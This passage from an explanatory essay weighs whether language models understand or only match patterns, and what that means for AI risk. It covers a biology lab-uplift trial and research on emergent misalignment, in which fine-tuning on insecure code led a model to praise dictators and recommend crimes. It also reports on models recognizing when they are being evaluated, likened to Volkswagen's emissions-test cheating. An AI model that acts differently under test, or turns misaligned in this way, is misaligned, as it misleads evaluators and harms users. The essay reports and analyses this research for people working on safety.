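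The LiveCodeBench example is less dramatic than it sounds. According to a note beneath the post, the hard set had only 15 problems. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each, or three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Not every group's forecasts were too low, either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a different survey, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth.

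These results suggest that "it's only pattern matching" is a poor reason to expect a benchmark score to stop rising, though none of them shows that the people who made low forecasts doubted that models understand.

### Novices in the laboratory

The two views disagree more sharply about how well a high test score predicts performance outside the test. In biology, for example, leading experts averaged 22% on a set of difficult questions about virus experiments, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. If those scores carried over to practice, a chatbot would give a beginner expert-level advice.

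*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without language models, and the other half to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main question was how many would finish the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

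| Share finishing the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when the team planned the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Forecasters overestimated how much models would help in practice, even though experts had underestimated benchmark scores. The trial is weak evidence that models gave no help, because so few people finished. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

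One possible reason for the gap between the test and the laboratory is that text can't teach hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. If this explained the whole gap, the trial would be little evidence about whether models understand biology, since a good surgeon couldn't teach surgery by letter either. But novices also fall short of the models when no hands-on skill is needed. *Hindustan Times* reports that novices who took the virology test with a model's help scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone.

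In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chats and notebooks to examine a step that needs no manual skill, choosing which pieces of DNA fit together. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) then assembled them correctly, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may also have been better with their hands, so the others might not have done as well with the right pieces and method.

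The models had often given wrong advice at this step, which supports the sceptic's reading of their test scores. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. There doesn't seem to be a published laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Harm without understanding

A model that understands nothing can still be misused or cause accidents if it can do damage, or if people rely on it for something it can't do. For example, a model that only matches patterns could still be dangerous if used to attack computers, since many computers have well-known weaknesses.

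Sceptics and optimists about understanding in language models both have reasons to worry about safety, because brittle competence, which depends on familiar cases, fails differently from robust competence. A brittle system can pass every test its developers think of and then fail on a case that nobody foresaw, which makes accidents more likely. Robust competence is more worrying if a system pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend. A brittle system would probably fail at the first unusual obstacle, and somebody might notice, while a robust one could find a way round it.

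Ordinary accuracy scores don't separate these cases. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares two agents that are each 70% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it does reliably, but the second is unreliable on every task and would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

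An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked might prefer the erratic agent. If its failures are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, whereas the consistent agent would never succeed against a target it can't handle. A model may therefore be too unreliable for a company to use but still useful for attacking that company. Retrying is less useful in laboratory work, where an attempt can take days and a failure may not reveal which step went wrong.

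Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Reliability included consistency, coping with small changes in the environment, knowing when a task has gone wrong, and failing in ways that people can repair. Only some of these have much to do with understanding; consistency, for example, does not require it, since a pocket calculator is perfectly consistent.

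### Knowing what people want

Older arguments about AI risk often featured a machine that pursues a goal to absurd lengths. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells a version in which an AI can never be certain that it has counted its paperclips correctly, so it turns the whole solar system into machinery for checking the count. The article argues that today's models make this scenario less plausible, because they learn from human text and behave in quite human ways. Someone who asks a chatbot to count paperclips doesn't need to tell it not to destroy the solar system.

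If models do grasp what people mean and value, one obstacle to making AI safe is smaller than it once looked. But a model can represent human values accurately without acting on them. In the paperclip thought experiment, the machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue the goal they gave it, which was to make as many paperclips as possible. A better grasp of human values would make a model better at helping people, but also better at deceiving them, just as a con artist benefits from understanding what his victims want.

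A sceptic worries instead that a model whose talk about values is only adapted from text may be reliable in familiar situations but go wrong in new ones, even without a bad goal. Better training examples might fix that, but they wouldn't necessarily fix a model that knows what people want and does something else.

### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is probably the better guide to how often it happens. *Transplanting,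 inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the effect varies across questions.

In the control, the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to have responded to what the code implied about the person supplying it, since someone who slips flaws into code for an unsuspecting user is behaving badly, unlike a teacher who shows the same flaws to students.

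Several teams have looked for the mechanism inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the old behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the relevant signals were present before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

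Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features to ordinary web text and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those stories didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers derived from the same content did. Apparently, training a model to answer as a villain would changes its behavior more reliably than training it on stories about villains.

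A sceptic can call all of this pattern matching on types of people, because in human writing, people who sabotage code also tend to say other bad things. That may be right, but such patterns are much more abstract than surface word statistics, and the safety problem remains. The fine-tuned model presumably still knew what people value, since so few examples restored its old behaviour, but narrow training had changed how it used that knowledge. The explanation matters for prevention. If flawed code were the cause, developers could filter it out, but if the implied intent is the cause, they also have to consider what intent each example suggests.

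### Models that recognize a test

Developers test models for such behaviour before release, which works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. The benchmark mixes transcripts of current safety tests with transcripts of real use, and measures how well each model distinguishes them and how easy each test is to recognize.

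*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it examined internally distinguished tests from ordinary use at some layers. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model wrote about being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

A system can recognize a test without understanding what a test is. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran their pollution controls properly only during those tests. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, whereas a model could learn to do the same in training, but the test results are misleading either way. A model that internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use may still behave the same in both. To show that the distinction affects behaviour, researchers have to alter it inside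 the model and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the game board.

Whether a model understands its situation affects how testers can keep it from recognizing a test. If it relies on shallow cues, such as oddly tidy scenarios, testers can copy the style of real conversations. If it works out why anyone would set up the situation, every detail of the scenario has to make sense.

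### Overrating and underrating models

Bender's main concern is that fluent text leads readers to imagine a mind behind it, and so to trust it when they shouldn't. Israeli police trusted software in this way when they arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting. One of the organizers of the laboratory trial told *Hindustan Times* that models would often quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Over the weeks, participants who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those who couldn't use them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

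People can also overrate a model when they warn about it. A model that praises dictators after bad training may only be answering as a villain would, so its answers aren't evidence that it has a plan.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a warning because the system is "just" a pattern matcher. Someone who does this might skip safeguards against a model that can already help an attacker, or trust the result of a safety test that the model recognized as a test. The laboratory trial could also lead readers to this mistake. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk, and the models they tested are more than a year old.

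Which mistake is worse depends on the situation. Trusting a model too much is the greater danger when someone relies on it for medical advice. When a warning concerns a weapon, ignoring it could do irreversible harm, while taking needless precautions wastes time and money. But needless precautions can also do harm, which is a central claim of the "AI as normal technology" position.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric power, and it took about 40 years to work out how to reorganize factories around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out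 to be a normal technology. On misuse, the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends many defences spread across society rather than restricting access to powerful models, which relies on a single chokepoint.

Most of this holds whether or not models understand. If the obstacles are regulation, habits and the layout of workplaces, a model that understands everything would still spread slowly. Narayanan thinks models lag behind people in the kind of representations that support creativity, but he calls this a hypothesis. He also makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

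AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can set aside risks they class as speculative. It also rejects the claim that control is enough to keep AI safe even if its goals are wrong. Whether models understand or only match patterns matters most for this last disagreement, because a tool that fails outside familiar situations is easier to control than one that copes with new obstacles. Either kind is harder to control if it can recognize tests, because the people in charge need to know how it behaves when nobody is testing it.
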